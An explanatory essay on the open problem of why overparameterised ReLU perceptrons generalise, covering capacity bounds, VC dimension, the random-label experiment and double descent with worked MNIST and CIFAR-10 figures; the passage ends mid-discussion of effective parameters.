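# Why Simple ReLU Networks Generalise, and Why No General Theory Yet Explains or Predicts It

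## The network, the task and what is to be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A network generalises if it also gives right answers on examples not used in its training. Why large networks often generalise is an open problem in machine learning theory, even for the ReLU perceptron, one of the simplest deep networks. A ReLU perceptron is a fully-connected feedforward network whose hidden units output max(0, z). Researchers usually call it a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

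The units of such a network stand in layers. Each unit takes in the outputs of all units in the layer before ("fully-connected"), and nothing flows backwards ("feedforward"). A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number of its own, the bias, which counts as a weight too. If the sum z is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it outputs 0. The name for this rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With two hidden layers, the whole network is

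h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)
f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃

where x is the list of input numbers, each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of biases, and the maximum applies to every entry separately. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classification task it has one output, or score, per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The network thereby cuts the space of possible inputs into decision regions, one or more for each class, whose shapes are the subject of *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020).

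A function of this kind is piecewise linear. To see why, write the ReLU as Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, do: as z times a switch, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is not. Take some input x and note the position of every switch. The positions in the first hidden layer make up a diagonal matrix D₁ of ones and zeros, those in the second a matrix D₂, and for every input with the same positions

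f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

This multiplies out to Ax + c, where the matrix A and the list c are fixed. Because of the constant c, the stricter term is "piecewise affine", which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses. The inputs that share one pattern of switches form a region with flat sides, and neighbouring pieces of the function meet without a jump because max(0, z) is continuous.

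With a single input x, three hidden units are enough to make a small tent. The function max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. A sum of many tents of different heights can follow any continuous curve over a bounded interval as closely as one likes. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) restates the known result that, with more inputs, one hidden layer of finite size can still approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The form of the network therefore excludes very little, and a wide enough ReLU perceptron can approximate an absurd rule for reading digits as closely as a sensible one.

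### A network for handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it amounts to a list of 784 numbers. A typical ReLU perceptron for it has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs, or 784-512-512-10 for short. The weights are easy to count:

| Layer | Connections | Biases | Weights in all |
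|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 784 × 512 = 401,408 | 512 | 401,920 |
| Second hidden layer | 512 × 512 = 262,144 | 512 | 262,656 |
| Output layer | 512 × 10 = 5,120 | 10 | 5,130 |
| Whole network | 668,672 | 1,034 | 669,706 |

Gebodh goes through the same network layer by layer and arrives at the same total, about eleven weights per training image. The network is overparameterised, meaning it has more adjustable weights than training examples. By a stricter comparison, it also has more weights than target scores, of which there are ten per image, or 600,000 in total.

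Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights. A loss function L measures the quality of the network's answers as a single number. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, converts the ten scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct digit, averaged over the images. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and every step moves all the weights slightly downhill, from w to w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. The commonly used stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of images. Davel and colleagues worked out a fairly transparent form of the step for a ReLU perceptron. An image affects a weight between two hidden units only if both units are switched on for that image. Its contribution is then the activation entering the weight, multiplied by a sum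 over all active paths from there to the outputs, where each path supplies the product of its weights times the error at its end. The calculation uses only training images. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that every part of this procedure can be inspected. The procedure is hard to understand because so many parts interact.

The procedure works well. Debian's *mnist_mlp.md* reproduces an example script for the Keras software library that trains exactly this network in batches of 128 images. *mnist mlp*, the R version of the script, reports that the network gets 98.40% of the test images right after 20 passes through the training set. That is 160 errors in 10,000, where blind guessing would produce about 9,000. The script uses dropout, a precaution that switches off a random fifth of the hidden units at each training step.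 Davel and colleagues, who trained similar networks on MNIST without dropout to concentrate on the essential mechanisms of learning, remark that it does not add much to test accuracy in this setting.

### Training error and test error

The training error of a classifier f is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. The test error is the expected error on fresh examples from the same source, or in other words the probability that f misclassifies a new one. In symbols, with n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

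training error = (1/n) · (number of i with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)
test error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls the second quantity the population error. It compares this error to the average height in a large population, because we can only estimate either one from a sample. The 1.6% on MNIST is an estimate of the population error.

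The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network interpolates when it fits every training example, including any with a wrong label, so its training error is zero and its gap equals its test error. A small gap does not by itself mean that a network is accurate. A classifier that answers "3" to every image is wrong on roughly 90% of both old and new images, so its gap is close to zero. A theory needs to explain how a network can have both a very low training error and a small gap when it has enough weights to fit the training examples and still do badly on new ones.

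### What held-out images guarantee

Suppose that someone settles on a function f first and draws n labelled images afterwards. Each image is then like the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the test error, and the tosses are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the observed share of errors can stray from that probability:

P(|observed error − test error| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

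Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 held-out images, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if a network gets 1.6% of them wrong, its test error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3.0%. The margin is this wide because the inequality must also hold in the worst case, a function that is wrong half the time. For error rates as low as 1.6%, the normal approximation narrows the margin to about a quarter of a point. With either method, halving the margin takes four times as many images.

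The formula has no term for the number of weights. It holds for a network with 669,706 weights and for a rule with none, provided that f was chosen before the images were drawn.

Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied in the same way to the 60,000 training images, because the function depends on them. If it could, the formula would put the test error within 0.55 percentage points of the training error. But consider a lookup table that stores every training image with its label and answers "0" to any other image. Its training error is zero and its test error is around 90%. The table was certain to get every training image right, so its results on those images are not a random sample of its results on new ones.

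The same failure can occur without storage. With two possible labels for each of 20 images, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them. We can prepare one function in advance for each labelling, with its answers on all other images chosen by coin toss. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each function separately, but one of them will fit all 20 true labels, whatever they are. Choosing that function because it fits gives a classifier that is wrong half the time on new images. Gradient descent also selects a function by its fit to the training data, from a continuum of functions with 669,706 adjustable weights. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and test error are close for every function in a set at once. This guarantee weakens as the set's capacity, measured for instance by VC dimension, increases.

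Held-out images can gradually lose their value as a test when they are reused. If a researcher looks at the test score, changes the network and tests again on the same images, those images have helped choose the function they are meant to test. Dive into Deep Learning calls this adaptive overfitting, though it adds that worst-case analyses may be too pessimistic.

Even an untouched test set only measures the error rate of one particular setting of the weights. The margin of 1.4 points would be the same for a classifier that reached that rate in a different way. The figure also does not carry over to a network twice as wide, or to one trained on a tenth of the images; each needs its own training run and measurement. *Basics of generalization theory*, a set of Princeton University lecture notes, states that an experimenter with held-out data can estimate the generalisation gap without theory.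 It gives the purpose of the theory as understanding how the choice of architecture, algorithm and training data leads to good generalisation.

### Explaining and predicting

Explaining the low test error and predicting it are therefore separate demands on a theory. Explaining it means identifying which property of the network, the training and the data produces it. That property must be definite enough to check, and it must distinguish the trained network from the lookup table, since both can be right on all 60,000 training images. Predicting the test error means working it out before measuring it, using the network, the training procedure and the training data, either before training or from the trained weights. Setting aside some of the training images and counting the errors on those does not qualify, because that is only a measurement with a smaller test set.

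Researchers can predict a network's performance without being able to explain it. They make such forecasts with empirical scaling laws, by which performance improves regularly as models and datasets grow. In Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA*, a news report of May 2026, the Harvard physicist Alexander Atanasov compares the situation to astronomy between Kepler and Newton, when astronomers had laws for how the planets move but could not explain why. The widespread belief that training favours simple functions, by contrast, offers a possible explanation but no numerical predictions. It may well be true, but Simon and colleagues list it among the open questions because researchers have made it precise only in highly specific settings. Until someone finds a general way to measure "simple", the belief cannot be used to calculate a network's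 test error in general.

Marelie Davel of North-West University in South Africa wrote in *Activation gap generators in neural networks* (2019) that no framework exists that can explain and predict the generalisation of deep networks in general circumstances, and that the question "has not been addressed" even for fully-connected ReLU networks with few hidden layers. *Using Summary Layers to Probe Neural Network Behaviour* (Davel, 2020) repeats the statement but changes "addressed" to "answered". The second wording is fairer, because others had addressed the question. Davel and colleagues cite, for example, a 2019 analysis by Brutzkus and Globerson of why larger networks generalise better on a small logical problem. Davel worked out the exact conditions under which a network with an added layer of two units classifies a given set of images correctly, but acknowledges that this does not describe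 how the network generalises. The result does not explain why the conditions should hold for images that the network was not trained on.

Davel and colleagues trained ReLU perceptrons with 100 units per layer on MNIST and kept adding layers, each with about 10,000 weights. The test error fell at first, then levelled off, and had not risen again at 20 hidden layers. Having few weights relative to the number of training examples leaves a model little room to go wrong, but it does not explain why these networks generalise. Davel and colleagues conclude that having few weights is sufficient for good generalisation but has not been shown to be necessary. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes good test results from models of overwhelming capacity as an "apparent paradox", but on this reading they do not contradict the classical theory. The theory offers no useful guarantee for these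 networks, so some other property has to account for their success.

Davel's verdict has held up. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning to arrive, but in April 2026 they wrote that "we have no unified scientific framework" for why or how networks perform as they do. *Deep lifts* (October 2026) again starts from the difficulty that overparameterised networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. There are new candidates for a general theory. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) prove for squared loss that the changes in a network's outputs on the training examples exactly determine the changes in its outputs on test examples. However, this relation depends on the path the weights took during training, so it can be used only after the network has been trained.

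## Capacity: how much a network can fit

Classical learning theory accounts for choosing among many prepared functions, such as the million for 20 images, by widening Hoeffding's margin as the number of functions grows.

Suppose K functions stand ready before anyone draws the n examples. For each of them, the probability that its observed error is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that at least one is off cannot exceed the sum of these K probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound:

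P(some function is off by t or more) ≤ 2K·exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence the margin is now t = √(ln(40K) / 2n). It depends on K only through the logarithm, so it grows slowly with the number of functions. With 60,000 images, going from one function to a million raises the margin from 0.55 to 1.2 percentage points. With 20 images and 2²⁰ functions the margin is 66 points, and the function picked for its fit has a gap of 50 points, which is within that margin.

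The networks that a computer can store also form a finite set. If each of the 669,706 weights of the MNIST network takes up 32 bits, K is 2 to the power of 21,430,592 and t is about 11. The bound then guarantees only that the test error exceeds the training error by at most about 1,100 percentage points. Such a bound is called vacuous because it holds for any classifier. With 60,000 images, the margin would fall below 100 points only if each weight took up no more than about a quarter of a bit.

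Because the margin holds for all K functions at once, it holds for whichever one the training picks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, state the exact condition for uniform convergence. A class of functions, such as all those that one network can compute with different weights, meets it if for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some number of examples guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and test error of every function in the class differ by at most ε. That number must be enough whatever the source of the data.

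### Shattering and VC dimension

In theory weights are real numbers, so K is infinite and the union bound fails. But two networks that give the same answers on all the images in question can count as one. For a task with two labels, the growth function Π(m) is the largest number of ways a class of functions can label m inputs. For example, the rule "answer 1 if x is greater than a", where x is a single number, has infinitely many possible thresholds a. These thresholds can label m points in only m + 1 ways, depending on how many points lie to the right of the threshold.

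A class shatters a set of m inputs if it can produce all 2ᵐ labellings of them. Its VC dimension D, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules have D = 1, because no threshold can label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Straight lines in a plane have D = 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but not all sixteen labellings of any four points. The number of weights can be a poor guide to D. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one weight, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

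The test error depends on infinitely many possible inputs, so counting labellings of the training set is not yet enough. The proof gets round this by imagining a second sample of n examples. If some function's training error is far from its test error, its error rates on the two samples will probably be far apart as well. On the 2n inputs of both samples together there are at most Π(2n) labellings to consider, and the union bound works for those. Vapnik and Chervonenkis arrived at this result in 1971:

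P(for some function, training and test error differ by more than t) ≤ 4·Π(2n)·exp(−nt²/8)

It is useful only if Π(2n) grows more slowly than the last factor shrinks. A lemma by Sauer and Shelah, which de Mello (2019), in *On the Complexity of Labeled Datasets*, writes out, ensures this when D is finite. Π(m) is at most the number of ways to pick D or fewer items out of m, and for m ≥ D that is at most (em/D)ᴰ. So up to D points the number of labellings can double with every new point, but after that it grows only like a power of m. Solving for t gives the bound on the generalisation gap, with probability at least 1 − δ:

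gap ≤ √( (8/n) · (D·ln(2en/D) + ln(4/δ)) )

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the theory as a relation between VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. A lower VC dimension allows a smaller sample, higher accuracy or higher confidence.

The formula is very conservative. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 7 points for straight lines in a plane. For a linear classifier on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, D = 785 and the margin is 79 points, which is useless, even though the classifier has only one weight for every 76 images. Above D ≈ 1,370 the margin exceeds 100 points. Sharper versions of the bound exist, but none comes close to giving a useful margin for a ReLU perceptron of ordinary size.

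### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, almost completely settled how the VC dimension D depends on network size. For a ReLU network with W weights, L layers (counting the output layer) and one output whose sign is the answer, D is at most of order W·L·log W. They also constructed networks for which D is at least of order W·L·log(W/L). Among networks with equally many weights, deeper ones can therefore have a larger D. By contrast, if the units output only 0 or 1, D is of order W·log W at any depth.

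Bartlett and colleagues derive the upper bound by counting the patterns of plus and minus signs that the network's outputs can produce on m fixed inputs as the weights vary. As long as no ReLU switches on or off for any of these inputs, each output is a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most L. A limited number of polynomials of limited degree can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. The proof counts these patterns layer by layer and compares the total with 2ᵐ, the number of possible patterns.

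The network used to prove the lower bound stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. Its first layer selects one of several stored numbers, and the later layers read off the digit that the input specifies. One weight can hold many labels this way if there are enough layers to extract them, which is why the bound contains the factor L.

Their upper bound has explicit constants, so the MNIST network can go into it. With a single output, for a two-class task such as telling odd digits from even ones, it is a 784-512-512-1 network with 665,089 weights. The formula is

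D ≤ L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)),

where S adds up, for each layer, all the weights up to and including that layer (here 1,731,585), and R is the sum of the units in each layer times the layer's number (512 + 2·512 + 3 = 1,539). This gives D ≤ 30.7 million.

Showing that the guarantee is vacuous requires a lower bound on D, because an upper bound leaves open the possibility that the true D is small. The near-matching lower bound applies only to specially designed networks. *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (Vershynin, 2020) recounts an argument that Eric Baum made in 1988 for units with outputs 0 and 1, and this argument also works here, with ridges that each use three ReLU units. If the points are in general position, a hyperplane through any 784 of them misses all the others. Three units in the first hidden layer can make a thin ridge along that hyperplane,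 with height 1 on those 784 points and 0 on the rest. The 512 units make 170 such ridges, enough to mark 133,280 points, and one unit in the second hidden layer passes on the sum. In any labelling of 266,560 points, the smaller class has at most 133,280 points, so the network can realise every such labelling by marking that class.

So the VC dimension D lies between 266,560 and 30.7 million. The two samples in the proof have 120,000 inputs in total, fewer than the lower figure, so Π(120,000) = 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1971 result then bounds the gap at 333 percentage points. Apart from a negligible term for the confidence, this bound is the same for any training set smaller than D/2.

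### Fitting random signs

The VC dimension depends on the inputs that are easiest to shatter, and real images may be harder. Many pixels at the edges of MNIST images are always blank, for instance, so those images are not in general position. Vershynin defines memory capacity as the number of points that a network can label in any way when the points are not specially picked. It can't exceed the VC dimension.

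Rademacher complexity starts from the inputs that are actually there. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs, with σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and find the function h in the class H whose answers (+1 or −1) agree best with the tosses. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average result over all possible tosses:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n)·(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ]

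A class with only one function scores 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel out on average. A class that shatters the inputs scores 1. *Generalization in Deep Learning* restates the corresponding guarantee for a general loss. For two classes and the plain error rate it becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where R is the complexity averaged over draws of the inputs. If R is close to 1, the bound is vacuous again.

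R(H) uses the coin tosses in place of the true labels. A network therefore has the same Rademacher complexity on a set of photographs whether someone has labelled them carefully or at random.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran almost exactly this test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained each network once with the true labels, then again with the same settings after replacing every training label with a random one. Random labels give a network no information about the classes of new images, so its test accuracy should be about 10%, the same as guessing.

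Two of the networks were ReLU perceptrons, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three such layers. Zhang and colleagues cropped each image to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous one). The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by 5% with every pass through the data. For the following results, they used no dropout or other explicit precaution against overfitting.

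| Hidden layers | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,209,866 | true | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| 1 | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| 3 | 1,735,178 | true | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| 3 | 1,735,178 | random | 100.0% | 10.48% |

The network with three hidden layers fitted all 50,000 random labels, and the one with a single hidden layer missed about 330. Since ten classes are at least as hard to fit as two, the Rademacher complexity of such networks on these images should be close to 1. Rademacher complexity is an average over all random labellings, and the experiment used only one per network, but a class of networks that could fit only a few special labellings would be very unlikely to fit one drawn at random.

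For perceptrons, the contrast between true and random labels is smaller than the paper's reputation suggests. With three hidden layers, the gap between training and test accuracy is 48 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Even with true labels, the network generalises poorly, getting about half of the new photographs wrong, although its accuracy is five times that of guessing. The paper's striking cases are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, also fitted the random labels completely, but with true labels it reached 85.75% on the test images without any precautions against overfitting. It has nearly as many weights as the larger perceptron and the same ability to fit noise on this training set, but makes less than a third of the errors. A capacity measure that has already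 reached its maximum for both networks cannot distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the learning rate to fit random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They also replaced the images with random pixels. The convolutional network fitted these faster than real images with random labels, possibly because random images lie further apart. They conclude that what makes these networks easy to train must differ from what makes them generalise.

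### A network for any labels

Zhang and colleagues add a construction that shows without any training how n units can fit n images. All the hidden units look at the image z through the same list of weights a, so each image shrinks to one number, x = a·z. The network is

c(z) = w₁·max(0, x − b₁) + … + wₙ·max(0, x − bₙ).

The weights follow in three steps:

1. Choose a so that the n images give n different numbers, and sort these: x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Almost any a will do if no two images are identical.
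2. Place one threshold just before each number, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The first image now switches on only the first unit, the second image the first two, and so on.
3. Set w₁ so that the first image gets its label, then w₂ so that the second does, and continue. Each new unit is off for all the earlier images, so it can't spoil what is already right.

A network with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 can fit three images with x = 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 0 and 1. The first image requires 0.5·w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5·2 + 0.5·w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6, and the third gives w₃ = 10. The resulting function rises to 2 between the first two points and falls to −2 between the next two. If the labels keep alternating, the weights continue with −14, 18 and so on. Capacity measures based on the size of the weights rather than their number can distinguish such a function from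 one that oscillates less.

The construction has 2n + d weights for inputs of d numbers: n thresholds, n output weights and the d entries of a. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images that is 102,352, far fewer than either perceptron has. The count is this low because all 50,000 hidden units share one list of incoming weights. In a fully-connected network each unit has its own list, which would bring the total to about 118 million. With 512 hidden units, the construction fits only 512 images. Vershynin notes that Zhang and colleagues' network is not fully connected, and credits later work by Yun and others with proving that the memory capacity of ReLU networks is proportional to the number of connections. Proofs of this kind establish that fitting weights exist, but it was the experiment that showed gradient descent finds such weights.

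### What follows from a vacuous bound

The case against capacity as the explanation rests on three premises:

1. The network can fit any labels on the training images.
2. A bound that covers every function the network can compute, and that does not depend on the labels, has to be true for random labels as well. There the gap is as large as guessing makes it, about 90 points with ten classes.
3. The bound for the true labels is the same number.

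So no such bound can guarantee better accuracy than guessing on the true labels. The first premise is an experimental result for the CIFAR-10 perceptrons, and the other two are logic. The network may still generalise well, because capacity bounds show only that a small capacity is sufficient for a small gap, not that it is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise takes the random-label result to mean that bounds based only on the architecture are too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

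There is a theorem that seems to supply the converse. For two classes, a finite VC dimension is not only sufficient but also necessary for uniform convergence, and for learnability. A class is learnable if some training method comes close to the best function in the class with a number of examples that is enough for every source of data. The proof of necessity also applies to limited training sets, so it can be tried on the MNIST network. Take 120,000 points that the network shatters, label them by coin toss and let a training method see 60,000 random draws. At least half of the points remain unseen, and on those any method is right only half the time on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 25%, even though some setting of the weights gets every point right. (The no-free-lunch theorem rests on the same idea.)

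This proves that, for any training method, there is some task on which the network does badly. Handwritten digits are not such a task, since their labels did not come from coin tosses. "Necessary" here means necessary for success on all tasks. *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that lower bounds in general hold for a worst-case source of data, which may not be the source at hand. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) applies this point to uniform convergence, which can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular source of data.

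A much older method, the nearest-neighbour rule, shows why the distinction matters. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It fits all training labels, even random ones (as long as no input occurs twice with different labels), and its VC dimension is infinite. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) works out a case where the right answer is always the same but 10% of all labels are wrong at random. The best possible classifier has an error of 10%. The nearest-neighbour rule has an error of about 18%, because it errs when either the stored label or the new one is wrong, but not both. This is far below the 50% error of guessing, and with clean labels the rule would make no errors. Nearby inputs have the same right answer in this example, and the rule's capacity does not reflect that.

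Capacity is also the wrong quantity for explaining a trained network's test error, because it is a property of a class of functions. The test error depends on the one function the network computes and on the source of the data, and it would be the same whether that function was picked from a class of two or of infinitely many. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that a class can have low capacity even if every function in it is complicated, as long as there are few of them. A capacity bound thus limits how much we can trust a training error before looking at test images, and it may be uninformative about a network that works well.

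### Ranking the functions

These problems with capacity bounds were known before deep learning. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the classical bounds as worst-case and therefore loose, and note that practitioners do not use them directly to design learning algorithms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning (2021)* traces a different kind of guarantee to 1978. It relies on the stability of a training method, meaning how little its result changes when one training example is changed. The guarantee's originators needed it because uniform convergence gave no useful guarantee for nearest-neighbour rules.

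The random-label experiment also rules out the simplest version of a better defence of capacity than the claim that the bounds are loose. In this defence, the class of all functions the network can compute is too large a class to measure, because gradient descent may reach only a small part of it, and the capacity of that part, called the effective capacity, may be low. But the same training procedure with the same settings also reached functions that fit noise, so the set of all functions it can reach is rich too.

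A more careful version ranks the functions instead of excluding any. Vapnik called it structural risk minimisation. Before seeing the data, one arranges the functions in a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, …, H_N with increasing capacity. Each class Hᵢ has its own margin εᵢ, and to make all the margins hold at once it is enough to divide the failure probability δ by N. One then chooses the function that minimises

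training error + εᵢ,

where i is the first class that contains the function. The ranking is nearly free. With 100 classes, the term ln(4/δ) in the VC bound increases by 4.6, which is negligible next to the term with D. In return, a function from an early class keeps its narrow margin even if the later classes can fit anything.

This avoids the second premise, because the bound now depends on where the trained network stands in the ranking. The bound can be tight for a network trained on true labels and vacuous for one trained on random labels, provided the ranking puts the two in different places. Ranking by the number of weights cannot separate them, since both networks have the same number.

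Weight decay, a common precaution that adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, is an obvious candidate for a practical counterpart. Zhang and colleagues found that it made little difference to test accuracy, which went from 52.39% to 53.35% for the perceptron with three hidden layers and from 50.51% to 50.39% for the smaller one. With weight decay, the two networks still fitted 100% and 99.21% of the random labels. Only one of the four architectures tested, a small version of the convolutional network AlexNet, failed to fit them. These runs used default strengths, and a strong enough penalty would stop any network from fitting noise. But the perceptrons did about as well on new images without the penalty, so it cannot be the reason for their success. If a ranking by size explains that success, training must favour the early classes even without an explicit penalty.

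## Larger networks and wrong labels

In experiments, widening a network that already fits every training example usually lowers its test error. The extra weights can't reduce the training error and only add capacity, so if capacity governed the test error, widening the network should raise it.

### Widening a network that already fits

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained ReLU perceptrons with one hidden layer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset they trained thirteen networks, doubling the number of hidden units from 8 to 32,768. They used no weight decay or dropout, and stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error,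 but the test error kept falling well beyond that size. The widest network for CIFAR-10 has about 100 million weights, 256 times as many as the one with 128 units, and the upper bound on its VC dimension is higher by an even larger factor.

Steps of this size can skip what happens near the interpolation threshold, the point where interpolation begins. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at this point by training fully-connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, using squared loss. Each image had ten target scores, which makes 40,000 targets in total. A network with H hidden units had 795H + 10 weights. The threshold appeared at about 50 hidden units, where the network had about as many weights as targets. As the width grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the threshold,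 then fell again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and above it from random weights. The peak is at the threshold, so this change in procedure could have produced it. However, the double descent was still discernible, though the results varied more, when they started all the networks from random weights. They do not state the activation function of these networks, but they found the same curve with random ReLU features. These are hidden units whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values, so training sets only the output weights. On 10,000 MNIST images, a related model with random wave-shaped features had no predictive ability at the threshold, but with more features it became more accurate than the best of the small models.

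The peak is easy to miss because it occupies a narrow range of sizes. Belkin and colleagues also point out that explicit penalties on the weights, or stopping training once the test error no longer improves, can flatten it. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the width from 2 to 10,000 units on MNIST, but ten units or fewer were enough to fit every training set, so only the second descent was visible.

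### A peak in least squares

With random features, finding the output weights is a linear regression problem. The peak already appears in the simplest version, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives its exact height. Each of n examples has p features, which are independent standard normal numbers ("isotropic Gaussian"). The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares has one best solution when there are fewer features than examples. With more features than examples, infinitely many solutions fit exactly, and the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

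Noise in the training labels distorts the fitted coefficients. The resulting part of the expected squared error on new examples is

σ² · p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,
σ² · n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

With 100 examples this gives:

| Features | Calculation | Noise part, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 95/4 | 23.75 |
| 105 | 100/4 | 25.00 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 | 0.11 |

From 99 to 101 features the expected error is infinite.

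A single training example shows why. Suppose its label contains a noise value of 1, which the fit has to reproduce. With one feature of value x, the coefficient must be 1/x, which is enormous if x is near zero. With 1,000 features, the model can spread the fit across many small coefficients, and the smallest that fit have squares that sum to only about 1/1,000. The prediction on a new example with unrelated features then shifts by about 0.03. At the threshold, exactly one solution fits the training data, and it may be a bad one. Many solutions fit beyond the threshold, so a rule that prefers small coefficients can select one that has them. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with ten data points on a line. They measure the norm of the fitted curve's coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares, here rescaled for the number of features). It is about 695 with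 40 random ReLU features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looks smoother.

Besides the error from noise, preferring small coefficients adds error by shrinking the true ones. Above the threshold, the fit recovers on average only the share n/p of their squared length, so with 100 examples and 1,000 features it misses 90% of the signal. Whether more features reduce the total error therefore depends on the data. One case in Belkin, Hsu and Xu has 40 training examples and 100 relevant features, with a signal 25 times as strong as the noise. If the features are added in random order, the expected error is 1.04 with no features, infinite around 40 and 0.67 with all 100. If the most useful features are added first, the lowest error comes at or before 40 features, as classical theory predicts.

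Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out which data favour the largest models. When the features are isotropic and no relevant feature is left out, the lowest error always lies below the threshold. A well-chosen penalty on the squared coefficients does better than interpolation at every size and removes the peak. If instead a few hidden factors determine the label and every feature is a noisy reading of them, each new feature adds information about those factors, and the error can keep falling as features are added without limit. Images, whose neighbouring pixels vary together, are arguably closer to the second case.

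*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces double descent curves to work on linear classifiers that predates the term, and adds that the curves may not occur with some loss functions. An explanation of generalisation therefore cannot rest on the peak, but it must account for the descent after it, where all the networks fit the training data equally well and the larger ones generalise better. The quantity it uses must not grow with width in that range, and must depend on which fitting function the training selects.

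### Counting effective parameters

The number of weights may be the wrong thing to plot error against. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue this for the models other than neural networks in which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues had found double descent. In the experiment with decision trees, a single tree grows until it can grow no further, and the model then gets larger by averaging over more trees. Neither way of adding parameters produces a second descent on its own, and the error peaks where the experiment switches from one to the other. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier.

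In least squares, the switch is easy to miss. Until the number of features reaches n, the number of training examples, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond n, the solution with the smallest coefficients is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features. Further features improve these combinations without adding coefficients to fit.

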